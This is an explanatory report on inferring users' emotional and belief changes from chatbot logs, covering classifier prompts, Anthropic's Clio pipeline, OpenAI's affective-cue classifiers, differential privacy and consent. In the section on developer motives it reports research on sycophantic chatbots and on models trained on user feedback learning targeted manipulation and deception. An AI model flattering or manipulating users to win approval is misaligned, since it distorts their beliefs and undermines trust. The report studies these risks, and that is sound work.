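# Tracking Emotional and Belief Shifts in Chatbot Logs with Privacy-Preserving Classifiers

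## What a conversation log can and cannot show about a person

Some companies that run chatbots now search stored conversations for signs of how users feel and what they believe. Staff do not read the chats. A program labels the messages (for example, as sad, affectionate or suspicious of a relative), and researchers study the totals. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used such programs to look for emotional cues in more than three million ChatGPT conversations. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reports that users' messages became slightly more positive during supportive conversations with its assistant, Claude.

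Most readers of these studies want to know whether the assistant changed how a person feels or thinks, and whether the change lasted. The studies start from logged text, which can look the same whether or not that happened.

### The contents of a log

The best-known public example is WildChat, a collection of real conversations whose makers gave people free access to ChatGPT models in exchange for permission to keep the transcripts. They also collected IP addresses and request headers, the technical details a browser sends with a message (*WildChat*, 2024). *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which uses a later, larger edition, lists the other fields: the model, the time, the number of turns, the language, the results of automatic moderation, and the user's country and state. No field records how users felt, what had happened to them that day, or what they did afterward.

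Identifying individual users in a chat log can take some guesswork. WildChat replaces each IP address with a hash, a scrambled code that is always the same for a given address. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used these codes, along with country and state, to link conversations that might come from one person. After excluding codes that appeared to come from shared networks, it had about 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million codes, or roughly 1.4 per code, and it treats its user-level results with caution. A family can share an address, and one person's address can change in the middle of a conversation. A developer can identify users more reliably because it can link labels to account identifiers, as Phang and colleagues did.

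Many conversations are also too short to show change, because they contain only one message from the user and there is no later one to compare it with. *WildFeedback* (2024) notes that most conversations in the original WildChat release consist of a single request and reply.

### A language model as classifier

In an invented conversation, a woman writes late one evening that her brother called her selfish in front of the whole family, that she is furious, and that he has never respected her. The assistant asks what led up to the remark, suggests that he may have been worried about money, and drafts a message she could send him. After half a dozen exchanges she writes "thanks, that helps" and leaves.

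A classifier is a program that assigns a label to a message or a conversation. In current studies it is usually a general-purpose language model given a written instruction, called a prompt. The prompt contains the category, a stretch of conversation with the message to judge marked, and an instruction to answer in a few words. In one prompt that Phang and colleagues print, the model must judge whether the assistant's message contains a pet name such as "honey" or "sweetie". It must use the earlier messages only as context and answer yes, no or unsure.

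To study the quarrel, a researcher could instead ask the model to rate how positive or negative the marked message is on a five-step scale, and run that prompt on the woman's first and last messages. The model would probably rate the first as very negative and the last as positive. These ratings measure *expressed sentiment*, which is how positive or negative the wording is rather than what the writer feels. The difference between the two ratings is the conversation's sentiment trajectory.

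A belief classifier needs a different question, such as whether the user says that her brother meant to hurt her, and how sure she seems. Her first message contains some evidence about this, but "Thanks, that helps" contains none.

### Why a developer would want to know

The clearest reason for this research is safety. Anthropic mentions systems that have encouraged unhealthy attachment or enabled delusional thinking, and worries that training or commercial pressure could lead an assistant to exploit users' emotions. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) presents such research as a guide to developing the product. Coding and mathematics tests will not show that a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier, and user complaints may not either if the people affected enjoy the conversations.

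The question also matters for how developers train their models. A common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, adjusts a model so that people approve of its answers more often. Approval depends partly on the person judging, so a model could gain it by helping the user or by making the user easier to please. In the quarrel, a reply that tells the woman she was entirely right may be rated as highly as one that helps her make peace, or higher. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) makes the general point that methods that treat preferences as fixed may implicitly reward a system for influencing those preferences in ways that users do not want. Real ratings suggest there is reason to worry. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions.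 In feedback from Claude users, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than usual. *WildFeedback* takes its training signal from satisfaction that users express in ordinary chats, so even a "thanks, that helps" can become a reward. These findings don't prove that a deployed model has learned to manipulate its users, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced such behaviour with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

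Influence may be good, bad or neutral. The assistant has changed the woman's beliefs for the better if she comes to believe, correctly, that her brother was frightened about money, but for the worse if she leaves convinced, without evidence, that he is a narcissist. Sharma and colleagues distinguish a change in behaviour, which technology causes all the time, from disempowerment, which they define as requiring inaccurate beliefs, or judgments and actions out of line with the person's own values. Some influence makes little difference to how people fare. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a British trial with 2,302 participants. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75 per cent reported following its advice, yet their well-being did not improve. A tone classifier cannot tell these cases apart, because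 the person may thank the assistant in all of them.

### Four claims about the quarrel

The woman's emotions, mood, beliefs or preferences might have changed. An emotion is a fairly brief reaction to something specific, such as her anger at the remark. A mood is more diffuse and usually lasts longer, like feeling low for the rest of the evening. A belief is something she thinks is true, with more or less confidence, such as that her brother meant to hurt her. A preference is a ranking of options, such as wanting to talk to a chatbot about the quarrel rather than to a friend.

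Someone who reads her transcript might then make any of four claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. Her wording changed between the start and the end.
2. Her feeling or her belief changed at that moment.
3. The change lasted.
4. The assistant caused it.

**The wording changed.** Showing this requires only the transcript and a classifier whose labels agree with those of careful human readers. That standard is achievable. *GenAI-DBT* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a program to score students' messages to two chatbots for practising mindfulness skills, on a scale from 0 (negative) to 10 (positive). Two people rated a sample without seeing the scores, and they agreed with the program on the direction of change in 82 per cent of 34 pairs of first and last messages. In the quarrel, hardly anyone would dispute that the wording went from "furious" to "thanks".

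To show that **the feeling or belief changed**, the researcher needs something from the woman besides her messages to the assistant. The simplest option is to ask her the same question before and after the chat, such as how she feels or how sure she is that he meant it. In the same trial, the students also picked one of five emoji before and after each practice session. Wording and mood were both scored from 0 to 10. Among students who used the chatbot built around a structured therapy programme, the wording score rose by an average of 4.28 points from first message to last, against 1.59 with a general-purpose chatbot, a statistically significant difference. Mood rose by 0.61 and 0.14, a difference that was not significant, and the median participant's mood in both groups did not change. With 14 and 13 people in the two groups, the trial was too small to rule out a real difference in mood,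 and a five-emoji scale is coarse. Still, anyone who had only the text would have reported a large improvement, while the students' own mood ratings barely changed.

Wording carries some information about feeling. *Manipulating emotions for ground truth emotion analysis* (2020) put participants into a happy, sad or neutral state and then had them write. Happy writers produced clearly more positive text than sad ones on all six measures of sentiment, but happy and neutral writers did not differ notably on any of them. If that carries over to chats, a classifier could detect the woman's distress at the start but barely distinguish whether she left content or merely composed. Her goodbye is also only three words long, while the texts in that study averaged more than 120. *Expressions Causing Differences in Emotion Recognition in Social Networking Service Documents* (2022) also compared writers'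 and readers' labels for Japanese posts and found that, of eight emotions, anger showed the widest gap between the two. A polite goodbye from someone who is still angry is a common example.

Beliefs are even harder to read from a log, because people do not usually state them. A *belief shift* is a change in what a person believes, or in how confidently she believes it, whether or not she says so. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested a situation close to the invented quarrel. They had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their past with a chatbot, randomly assigning each person to a flattering or non-flattering version. Afterwards, those who had used the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship.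 They also rated its answers more highly. So the woman who thanks the chatbot may now understand her brother better, or she may be more certain that he is at fault.

Self-report also has weaknesses, and OpenAI cautions that users' answers may not capture their true feelings. But an answer to a direct question about a feeling at least addresses that feeling, while a chat message like "Thanks, that helps" is partly politeness.

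**The change lasted.** To show this, the researcher has to ask the same person the question again after the conversation, at an interval chosen in advance. A week later the woman may still be calm and think better of her brother. Or she may have sent the message, received no reply, and be angrier than she was on the first evening. The original transcript would be the same in either case. Waiting for her to mention the quarrel in a later chat is not enough, since she may never do so. Sharma and colleagues searched for expressions of regret and similar signs that a conversation had misled someone, and they stress that finding none does not show that no harm occurred. A person can act on bad advice, regret it, and not return to say so.

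Feeling better after a chat may not lead to lasting improvement. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) gave 2,028 British adults a short chat every weekday for four weeks with a model adjusted to be anywhere from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. People felt better immediately after chatting with the warmer versions than with the colder ones, by about 2.5 percentage points. After the month, the two groups' emotional health did not differ discernibly, and the estimate was precise enough to exclude all but very small effects. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) asked people, before and after 28 days of daily chatbot use, whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and found that their preferences had shifted. In both trials, the researchers measured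 these outcomes by asking the participants.

A conversation log alone cannot show whether the assistant caused a change in someone's mood. Suppose a woman is angry when she talks to a chatbot and calmer a week later. The conversation may have calmed her, but so may sleep or an apology from her brother, or her anger may have faded on its own within a few days. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher needs to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The dependable way to do this is to randomly assign similar people to have the conversation or not, and following more people for longer is no substitute. Phang and colleagues tracked heavy users and found a small set whose conversations contained emotional cues increasingly often, but they could not tell whether the model or events in those users' lives caused the trend.

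A before-and-after comparison can overstate how much a chatbot helped, as a breakup trial shows. Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, assigned 254 adults either to one session with a chatbot that questions painful beliefs about the breakup, or to surveys alone. Among those who answered again after seven days, distress had fallen by 9.23 points with the chatbot and 3.68 points without it, and 68.5 per cent of the survey-only group had improved. Roughly two fifths of the improvement in the chatbot group would therefore have happened anyway. At about one month, the falls were 9.84 and 7.26 points, raising that share to nearly three quarters. The chatbot group had still improved more at both dates, which is decent evidence of an effect that lasts for weeks. However, a third of the participants had dropped out by day seven, and the comparison group had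 no conversation, so twenty minutes of writing about the breakup in a notebook might have helped as much as the chatbot.

A controlled study can measure only the effect of what differs between its groups. *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study, compared a stress-management chatbot that uses data from a wearable device with a plainer control chatbot. Users' ratings of their own state improved after sessions by about as much with either one, so the wearable data seem to have added little. Testing whether chatting itself helped would require a group without a chatbot.

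*Durable influence* means a change in a person's mood, beliefs or preferences that the assistant caused and that persists after the conversation. Cause and persistence need separate evidence. Cheng and colleagues established cause by random assignment, but they questioned participants straight after the chat, so nobody knows whether the participants were still as sure they were right a week later. Durable influence can also occur without any change in the person's wording during the chat. If the woman had signed off as angry as she arrived, a sentiment classifier would have detected no change, but she could still have thought about the remark on money for two days and then telephoned her brother.

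## Analysing conversations without reading them

A study of users' moods needs many thousands of private conversations. A long chat history gives a lot away even after the names are deleted, which would be the simplest way to prepare conversations for researchers to read. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, analysed complete ChatGPT histories that 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated. They used a program to remove messages in which people stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. Then they asked a freely downloadable language model to guess each person's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages.

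The model's F1 scores were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often a guess is right with how many of the true cases the model finds. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. When the model identified country or gender correctly, it typically needed only the first 5 per cent of the history. The country score may be too high, because Zaman and Garimella describe removing place names in one part of the paper and only counting them in another. Country and gender are also far from enough to identify someone, but wrong guesses can do harm too. The model classified half of the women as men and placed nobody aged 45 or over in the right bracket, partly because it treated technical knowledge as a sign of being male and young.

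Anthropic and OpenAI both let researchers study conversations without giving them the text. Anthropic's tool, Clio, gives researchers short descriptions of groups of conversations. OpenAI's method labels each conversation and links the labels to the user's account. Researchers can therefore compare a user's labels over time, which makes lasting change easier to study than it is with group descriptions.

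### How Clio works

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool that Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. The last section's example of the woman who quarrelled with her brother can also illustrate what happens to one conversation.

1. Clio draws a random sample of conversations. There are two ways to do this. Sampling conversations directly gives each one the same chance. Sampling the assistant's replies, and then keeping one per conversation, favours long conversations. If people in distress write at greater length, the second method will make distress look more common than it is. A yes-or-no screening question can also narrow the sample, for instance to conversations about family.
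2. A language model answers a fixed set of questions about each conversation. Tamkin and colleagues call each attribute a facet. One facet might be a summary, such as "the user wants help replying to a relative who insulted her", and the prompt tells the model to leave out private details. Ordinary code computes simpler facets, such as the number of turns.
3. Another program turns each summary into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar lists.
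4. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into groups, or clusters. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, k, which can run to many thousands. The algorithm starts with k provisional centres, assigns every summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until little changes. The quarrel would probably end up among other family arguments.
5. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A person who writes about the same quarrel two hundred times cannot form a cluster alone.
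6. A language model reads a sample of the summaries in each cluster and writes a title and a description, again with an instruction to omit private information. A further automated check removes any cluster whose description still contains some.
7. A model arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, which an analyst can browse as a map or a tree.

The analyst might see a cluster called "Advise on conflicts with family members" and its size, but not the woman's messages. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81.

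Someone studying mood would rely mostly on multiple-choice facets, such as "how positive is the user's first message?" and the same question about the last message. Clio counts these answers, which don't need clustering.

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, it analyses conversations without people reading them. For safety enforcement, however, it switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and it can link results back to accounts. A small number of authorised staff can then read conversations that its systems have flagged. Testing Clio also required people to read some real chats.

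### Clio's accuracy and privacy tests

Reviewers compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96 per cent of the summaries accurate. Half of the conversations came from ordinary traffic, and Anthropic's safety systems had flagged the other half. Most of the inaccurate summaries covered long conversations on several topics and left out some requests. The reviewers also checked 5,904 cluster assignments and found that about 3 per cent of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

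Tamkin and colleagues then tested the whole pipeline on 19,476 conversations that Claude had written in 15 languages on 20 broad topics, so they knew the correct topic of each. Clio recovered the topic with 94 per cent accuracy, against 5 per cent for random guessing, and stayed above 92 per cent in every language. On a similar set about harmful or unethical subjects, it reached 84 per cent. Model-written conversations are probably tidier than real ones, so the manual review is the better guide to Clio's accuracy in ordinary use.

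Both tests concern topics, which are much easier to recognise than feelings. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the original paper did not validate judgments about users' emotional state, and that nobody should cite its accuracy figures in support of them. So a researcher who uses Clio to study mood has to measure the accuracy of each mood question from scratch.

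For the privacy test, a language model rated text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), with 3 or more counting as acceptable. The model had rated 98 per cent of 1,237 test examples correctly. About 10 per cent of raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5 per cent after the summary step. Almost all the final cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

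This is encouraging but not conclusive. The paper gives the sample size as 5,000 conversations in one place and 25,000 in another. Its cost estimate assumes about 100 conversations per cluster, so 5,000 conversations would yield only 50 clusters. Finding no failures in 50 clusters is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6 per cent. With 25,000 conversations, the limit would be nearer 1 per cent. The judge looked for private details in each description, but did not test whether a determined person could identify someone by combining descriptions with outside information.

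### OpenAI's labels

Phang and colleagues tracked over time a group of heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, a spoken version of the chatbot. Each day they identified the 1,000 users who had sent the most messages in that mode and added anyone not already in the group. Once someone was added, automated classifiers labelled their conversations for the rest of the study. A random sample of voice users served for comparison.

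The classifiers processed transcripts and produced only labels, such as whether the user was seeking emotional support. The researchers did not read the conversations or store their text for the study. They kept an internal user identifier with each set of labels, which let them group one person's conversations and match them with that person's survey answers. They report that they did not use the identifier to attach any other information.

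This design is less flexible than Clio. Clio's clusters come from the conversations themselves, so they can reveal patterns nobody thought to look for, whereas a label exists only if somebody wrote a classifier for it in advance. But the design let OpenAI's researchers follow about 6,000 heavy users for three months.

Unlinked conversations cannot show how a person changes over weeks. Suppose 5 per cent of sampled conversations sound sad in April and 4 per cent in May. People may have cheered up, but the same drop would appear if sad users had left for another chatbot or contented users had started chatting more. A Clio study can compare the first and last messages of the quarrel, but it cannot show whether the woman came back three days later, angrier than before. With linked labels, a researcher could at least see that she had returned and how she sounded.

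Tracking the same person over time creates a more revealing record. A single label, such as "seeks support: yes", discloses little, but three months of dated labels for loneliness, distress and attachment to the chatbot amount to a rough diary of someone's moods. Anyone with access to both the labels and the account register, such as an employee, a hacker or a court, could identify that person. The sequence may also be unique to one person, so a friend who knows which evenings she was upset might recognise it without the register. A minimum group size cannot protect such a record, because the study needs a separate record for each person.

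Clio also handles account identifiers internally to count the accounts in each cluster, so Anthropic could link an account's conversations over time. Each study for outside researchers currently draws its own random sample, and Anthropic says it would reassess the privacy risks before supporting research that follows people.

### The 2026 pilot with outside researchers

For a long time, only AI companies could run such studies on their own traffic. Anthropic (2026) opened Clio to three outside groups and believes theirs were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data by external researchers. Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab studied how people work with Claude, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much time coding tools save. The Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford studied how people feel while using Claude and how that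 relates to Claude's behaviour, which is the closest of the three to the subject of this report.

Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 but did not see the conversations themselves. The groups wrote the questions, Anthropic's staff helped adapt them for Clio, and the company's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final version. Anthropic's staff then read every cluster description before passing it on. They altered or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 per cent of the clusters in each study, and say their redactions for misuse covered only descriptions of how users had got around Claude's safeguards.

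The contracts limited Anthropic's review to user privacy, confidential information, material that could help people break its rules, and factual accuracy. The groups may publish findings that embarrass the company, and Anthropic has released the outputs the groups received. This gives the groups real independence, but it is not complete, because Anthropic picked groups it already knew and had the final say over which data to share.

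#### Questions that worked on the wrong data

The main methodological problem was that nobody could check an answer against the conversation behind it. Anthropic's own researchers deal with this by rewording their questions many times over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't do that because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Instead, they tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations, and then ran them on Claude traffic.

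Some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. WildChat leans towards casual and creative use. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on it, they found many requests to write prompts for an image generator, which were not prominent among Claude's users. A question about the user's mood might work well on stories and small talk but give wrong answers on a long debugging session, where "this is killing me" refers to a missing bracket. In the Oxford study, Anthropic removed all results for one question because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions.

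Anthropic traces many such errors to questions that force an answer. In its example, a model that has to identify the user's attitude to running in every conversation will always find one, and may decide that someone who asks for book recommendations dislikes running because reading is done sitting down. Asking "What emotion is the user feeling?" can lead to the same mistake when the user has asked for a spreadsheet formula. The remedy is to offer "none" or "not clear" as an answer, or to use a separate classifier to pick out the relevant conversations first.

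Cluster sizes need similar care, because two runs on the same data will produce different clusters, and each conversation goes into only one cluster even though Anthropic estimates that about 10 per cent of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. Cluster descriptions can also be exaggerated, because the model that writes them is prompted to name harms clearly. A cluster called "uncritical sycophancy" may mostly contain conversations in which Claude agreed with someone who was right. Anthropic therefore recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters to find out what each category contains.

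None of this replaces checking labels against text from the service under study. Even a few hundred Claude conversations whose users had agreed to let researchers read them would have been a better test than WildChat.

#### The audit

Anthropic also asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the cluster descriptions. The team had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credit, with more available on request. It also had Anthropic's threat model, which sets out what an attacker might want, what they know and what counts as success.

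In Anthropic's published threat model, which the company updated after the audit, the attacker is a capable outsider. He has all the published data, full knowledge of the method, the best AI models, and anything the public could find online. He succeeds if he links an identifiable person to their use of Claude, learns a sensitive fact about such a person, or does the same for a small group or an organisation. He can succeed without narrowing the possibilities to one person. Narrowing them to twenty people might be harmless for a cluster about swimming but a serious breach for one about leaving a spouse.

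The Imperial team identified no users and found no violation of the threat model. It linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project because the cluster's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy harm, since the link exposed no person or organisation. However, it plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster and to make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases.

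The result is good evidence about these outputs but much weaker evidence about the system behind them, because the threat model excludes Anthropic's internal use of the tool and the security of its servers. The threat model does include an attacker who plants conversations to push a target's conversation into a revealing cluster, but this attack is judged far too difficult for the reward. The audit covered unlinked samples, so it is not evidence that a study following the same people for months would protect their privacy.

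### Differential privacy

Even a table of totals can reveal something about one person. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations, sorted by how frustrated the user was. The published figures are 70 per cent "low" and 29 per cent "medium", and Clio has suppressed the last category because it is too small. Subtraction shows that exactly one conversation was "high". Anthropic treats this as a harm only if it leads to a disclosure about someone identifiable. Still, a reader who knows from elsewhere that 99 of the users were not highly frustrated can infer that the last one was.

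*Differential privacy* limits what anyone can learn in this way, however much they already know. It requires that the published result would have been almost as likely if any one person's data had been missing. More exactly, let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let M be the procedure that turns data into a published result. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

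P(M(D) falls in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) falls in S).

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values protect more. At ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.7, so if someone thinks there is an even chance that the woman's conversation is in the data, seeing the result can raise his confidence to 73 per cent at most.

The usual way to meet this standard is to add random noise. For a count, the noise can come from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical with a sharp peak at zero. Its standard deviation is √2 × Δ/ε, where Δ is the most one person can change the count.

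If a pattern occurs in 1 of 6,000 conversations, a sample of 250,000 should contain about 42 cases. If each user can add only one conversation, Δ is 1, and at ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. The published count will be within 3 of the sample's true count 95% of the time. Random sampling causes more variation, with a standard deviation of about 6.5, so the privacy noise adds very little to the total error.

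If each user may add twenty conversations, Δ is 20 and the standard deviation rises to about 28. A true count of 42 might come out as 15 or 80, and it would come out below zero about one time in sixteen. Researchers could no longer be confident that the pattern exists.

A study of how common something is can keep only one conversation per user. A study of change needs several conversations from the same person, but it can reduce them to a single yes-or-no answer before adding the noise, such as whether the person's messages sounded sadder in the third month than in the first. It then publishes the number of people for whom the answer is yes. Each person changes that count by at most one, so the noise is back to 1.4. This protects only the published figure, and the company still has to hold the linked labels to compute it.

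Each additional published figure also weakens the privacy protection. Phang and colleagues' first set has 25 classifiers. If a study publishes one count per classifier with a total ε of 1, the simplest accounting rule gives each count an ε of only 1/25. The noise added to each count then has a standard deviation of about 35, even with one conversation per user. More refined rules require less noise, but a researcher who wants differential privacy still has good reason to decide in advance which few numbers matter.

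Written descriptions are harder to protect than counts because there is no obvious way to add noise to a sentence. Tamkin and colleagues give this as their reason for relying on several imperfect safeguards instead of a formal guarantee. A commentator quoted in jmason.ie's *Research highlight* (2026) was "mildly surprised" that Anthropic had not used a provable standard, though he conceded that differential privacy might have been overkill. The post introduces *Cliopatra*, a study of how to extract private information from this kind of summary.

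Google researchers proposed an alternative, Urania, in 2025. It uses differentially private methods to form clusters and choose keywords for each one. A language model then describes each cluster using only its keywords. The description is also differentially private, because any text based only on a differentially private result keeps the guarantee. These descriptions will probably be vaguer, and small clusters will probably be lost because their keywords are hard to tell from noise. This is a serious drawback for anyone looking for rare harms, although Clio isn't much use for those either. At 100 conversations to a cluster, 42 cases would probably be absorbed into a larger cluster.

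### What users find acceptable

People may object to a method even if it protects them well. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users and found that 82 per cent considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Even so, 47 per cent had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, and 35 per cent had discussed their finances.

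Each participant also read 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations, and rated how appropriate and how worrying each one was. The scenarios varied in who received the data, where, for what purpose and with what safeguards. Ratings changed detectably with informed consent, anonymisation and the removal of personal details, but not with whether the recipient was a hospital or a large technology company, or whether the purpose was research or advertising. This gives developers little reason to think that users will excuse weak safeguards because the research is worthwhile, although a null result doesn't prove that people are indifferent to purpose.

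The scenarios involved handing over conversations, so they don't show how people feel about a program that labels messages no one reads. They do suggest that consent deserves more attention than it has received. Tamkin and colleagues base their use of Clio on Anthropic's privacy policy, and Phang and colleagues refer to OpenAI's policy on user data. Tran and colleagues cite research showing that most users do not understand such documents. In the 2026 pilot, the people in METR's sample had opted in to letting Anthropic use their data to improve its models, but that is not agreement to a particular study. Explicit consent can also be opaque. Anthropic published the transcripts of its interviews with 1,250 professionals with their consent but, as Li (2026) notes, did not disclose the full consent process.

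Relying on a privacy policy for consent is harder to justify in a study of lasting change, because researchers have to contact participants anyway to ask how they feel before the conversations and weeks afterwards. They can ask for permission to link participants' labels at the same time. Some people will refuse, and those most attached to a chatbot, or most ashamed of what they tell it, may refuse more often.

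## Labelling emotional cues and checking the labels

Consent and privacy rules determine who may label a conversation, but they don't make the labels accurate. If a program labels the woman who quarrelled with her brother as attached to the chatbot because she typed "thanks", following her for three months will only repeat the mistake.

The best-documented set of labels is EmoClassifiersV1, which Phang and colleagues wrote for their study of ChatGPT. It detects *affective cues*, which are signs of emotion or attachment in a message, such as seeking comfort or using a pet name. OpenAI has published the prompts, so outsiders can try them on text they have permission to read. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the classifiers under the MIT licence, which permits almost any reuse (*Classifiers for "Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being in ChatGPT"*, 2025).

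### How the classifiers fit together

The set contains 25 classifiers on two levels. Five broad ones check a whole conversation for language that suggests loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-doubt or self-worth, or dependence on the model. Twenty narrower ones each look for a single cue. Every narrow classifier belongs to one or more of the broad ones and runs only if at least one of them returns "yes". Otherwise the program records "no" for that cue without examining the messages.

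| What the narrow classifier judges | Cues |
|---|---|
| A user's message (12 classifiers) | Affectionate or appreciative language; using the chatbot to relieve loneliness; attributing human qualities to it; wishing it had feelings; distress when it is unavailable; eagerness for the next chat; fear of addiction; language unacceptable between people; preferring the chatbot to humans for emotional talk; seeking support; sharing problems; trust in its support |
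| An assistant's message (6) | Pet names; affection; demands on the user; a wish for a particular outcome; personal questions; claims to be sentient |
| A user's message and the reply (2) | Asking for deeply private information; asking for or accepting a title such as "girlfriend" |

A classifier's target, such as the user's messages or the assistant's, matters to anyone who wants to know whether the user has changed. The assistant may use more pet names because OpenAI has updated the model, and Phang and colleagues warn that the model's "personality" can influence their results. Only the twelve user classifiers directly assess how the user writes.

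Running the broad classifiers first saves money, since many ChatGPT conversations have little emotional content, but it also hides the broad classifiers' errors. If they catch 80 per cent of the conversations in which users seek support, and the narrow classifier catches 90 per cent of the ones that reach it, together they find 72 per cent. A researcher who tested only the narrow classifier would report 90. Cues in otherwise unemotional conversations are especially easy to miss. If the assistant calls a cheerful user "honey" while planning her holiday, nothing in the conversation suggests loneliness or dependence, so the pet-name classifier may never run.

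Each narrow classifier is a short question inside a standard prompt. The prompt marks the message to judge and gives some general rules. The model must ignore image requests and any fiction the user is writing with the assistant's help. It should answer "no" if a message has no emotional content, and it may answer "no" if a message is too short to judge. Anyone who reuses the prompts should decide beforehand whether "unsure" counts as a no or removes the message from the total, because that choice can considerably change the measured rate of a rare cue.

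Some of the questions are precise. The one about the assistant's wishes comes with five worked examples, including "I want to help you with your problem", which counts, and "I hope you have a great day!", which does not. Other questions are looser, such as the one about affectionate language, which also covers appreciation and gives "Thank you for being here" as an indicator. The model could count the woman's "thanks, that helps" as appreciative or reject it as too short. If it counts such messages, the results will record ordinary politeness as affection for a chatbot.

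A classifier marks a whole conversation if it flags any single message in it. For each user, the researchers compute the share of conversations that a classifier has marked. In their analysis of everyday ChatGPT traffic, however, they used a variant in which the model reads the entire conversation and answers once. The two methods may have different error rates for the same cue.

Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against a small internal set of examples. They present the results as descriptive statistics across many conversations and do not claim high precision for any single conversation. They also found that users who called ChatGPT a friend in a survey tended to trigger more of the classifiers, which is mild evidence that the labels reflect something real.

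They later wrote EmoClassifiersV2, which has 53 classifiers, each with clarifying criteria and its own internal validation set. Alternative wordings are also available, so a researcher can ask the same question in several ways and, for example, count a cue only if the answers agree. That would remove answers that depend on phrasing, but not errors that the model makes under every wording. V2 has no broad classifiers to screen conversations first, so it avoids the hidden misses that screening can cause but costs more to run. Phang and colleagues used V2 only on the conversations from their trial, and most of their findings come from V1.

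### Why voice chats contain more cues

Before the main study, Phang and colleagues ran V1 on 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024, after removing personal details. Some conversations were typed, and the rest used one of ChatGPT's two voice modes. Standard Voice Mode converted speech to text and read the reply aloud, while Advanced Voice Mode processed the audio directly. Most cues appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text.

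Users choose whether to speak or type, so this does not show that talking aloud makes people more emotional. Someone who wants company may prefer to speak, while someone fixing a spreadsheet formula will probably type. If lifelike speech caused the cues, the newer and more lifelike Advanced Voice Mode should also have had more of them than the older voice mode, but it had slightly fewer. Phang and colleagues suggest that users may not yet have been used to the newer mode.

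When they randomly assigned people to voice or text, they found no clear evidence that voice users showed more cues, and typed replies triggered the assistant classifiers more often than spoken ones. They conclude that people who want emotional engagement tend to choose voice. The trial does not rule out an effect of voice, since the assigned tasks may have reduced emotional use, but it makes the threefold to tenfold gap very poor evidence of such an effect.

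Part of the gap may also come from the scoring rule. Phang and colleagues note that people who type often put several questions into one message, while people who speak ask them one at a time. A spoken conversation can therefore contain more messages on the same subject, and each extra message is another chance for a cue or an error.

### Long conversations collect errors

If a classifier wrongly answers "yes" to 1 per cent of messages that contain no cue, the chance that it makes no errors on n such messages is 0.99^n. It will therefore flag 1 − 0.99^n of n-message conversations that contain no cue, or 4.9 per cent of 5-message conversations and 39.5 per cent of 50-message ones.

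The same arithmetic applies to voice. If typed conversations had 10 messages and spoken ones had 30, the classifier would flag 9.6 per cent of the typed ones and 26 per cent of the spoken ones, a nearly threefold difference that comes entirely from errors. (These lengths are invented.)

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. Real errors probably cluster, because a classifier that mistakes one person's sarcasm for affection is likely to do so throughout the chat. Clustering lowers the 39.5 per cent figure, but long conversations are still more likely than short ones to be wrongly flagged. This matters in studies that follow people over time, because a user whose conversations grew from 5 messages to 50 over three months could appear to become much more attached to the chatbot when she had only become more talkative.

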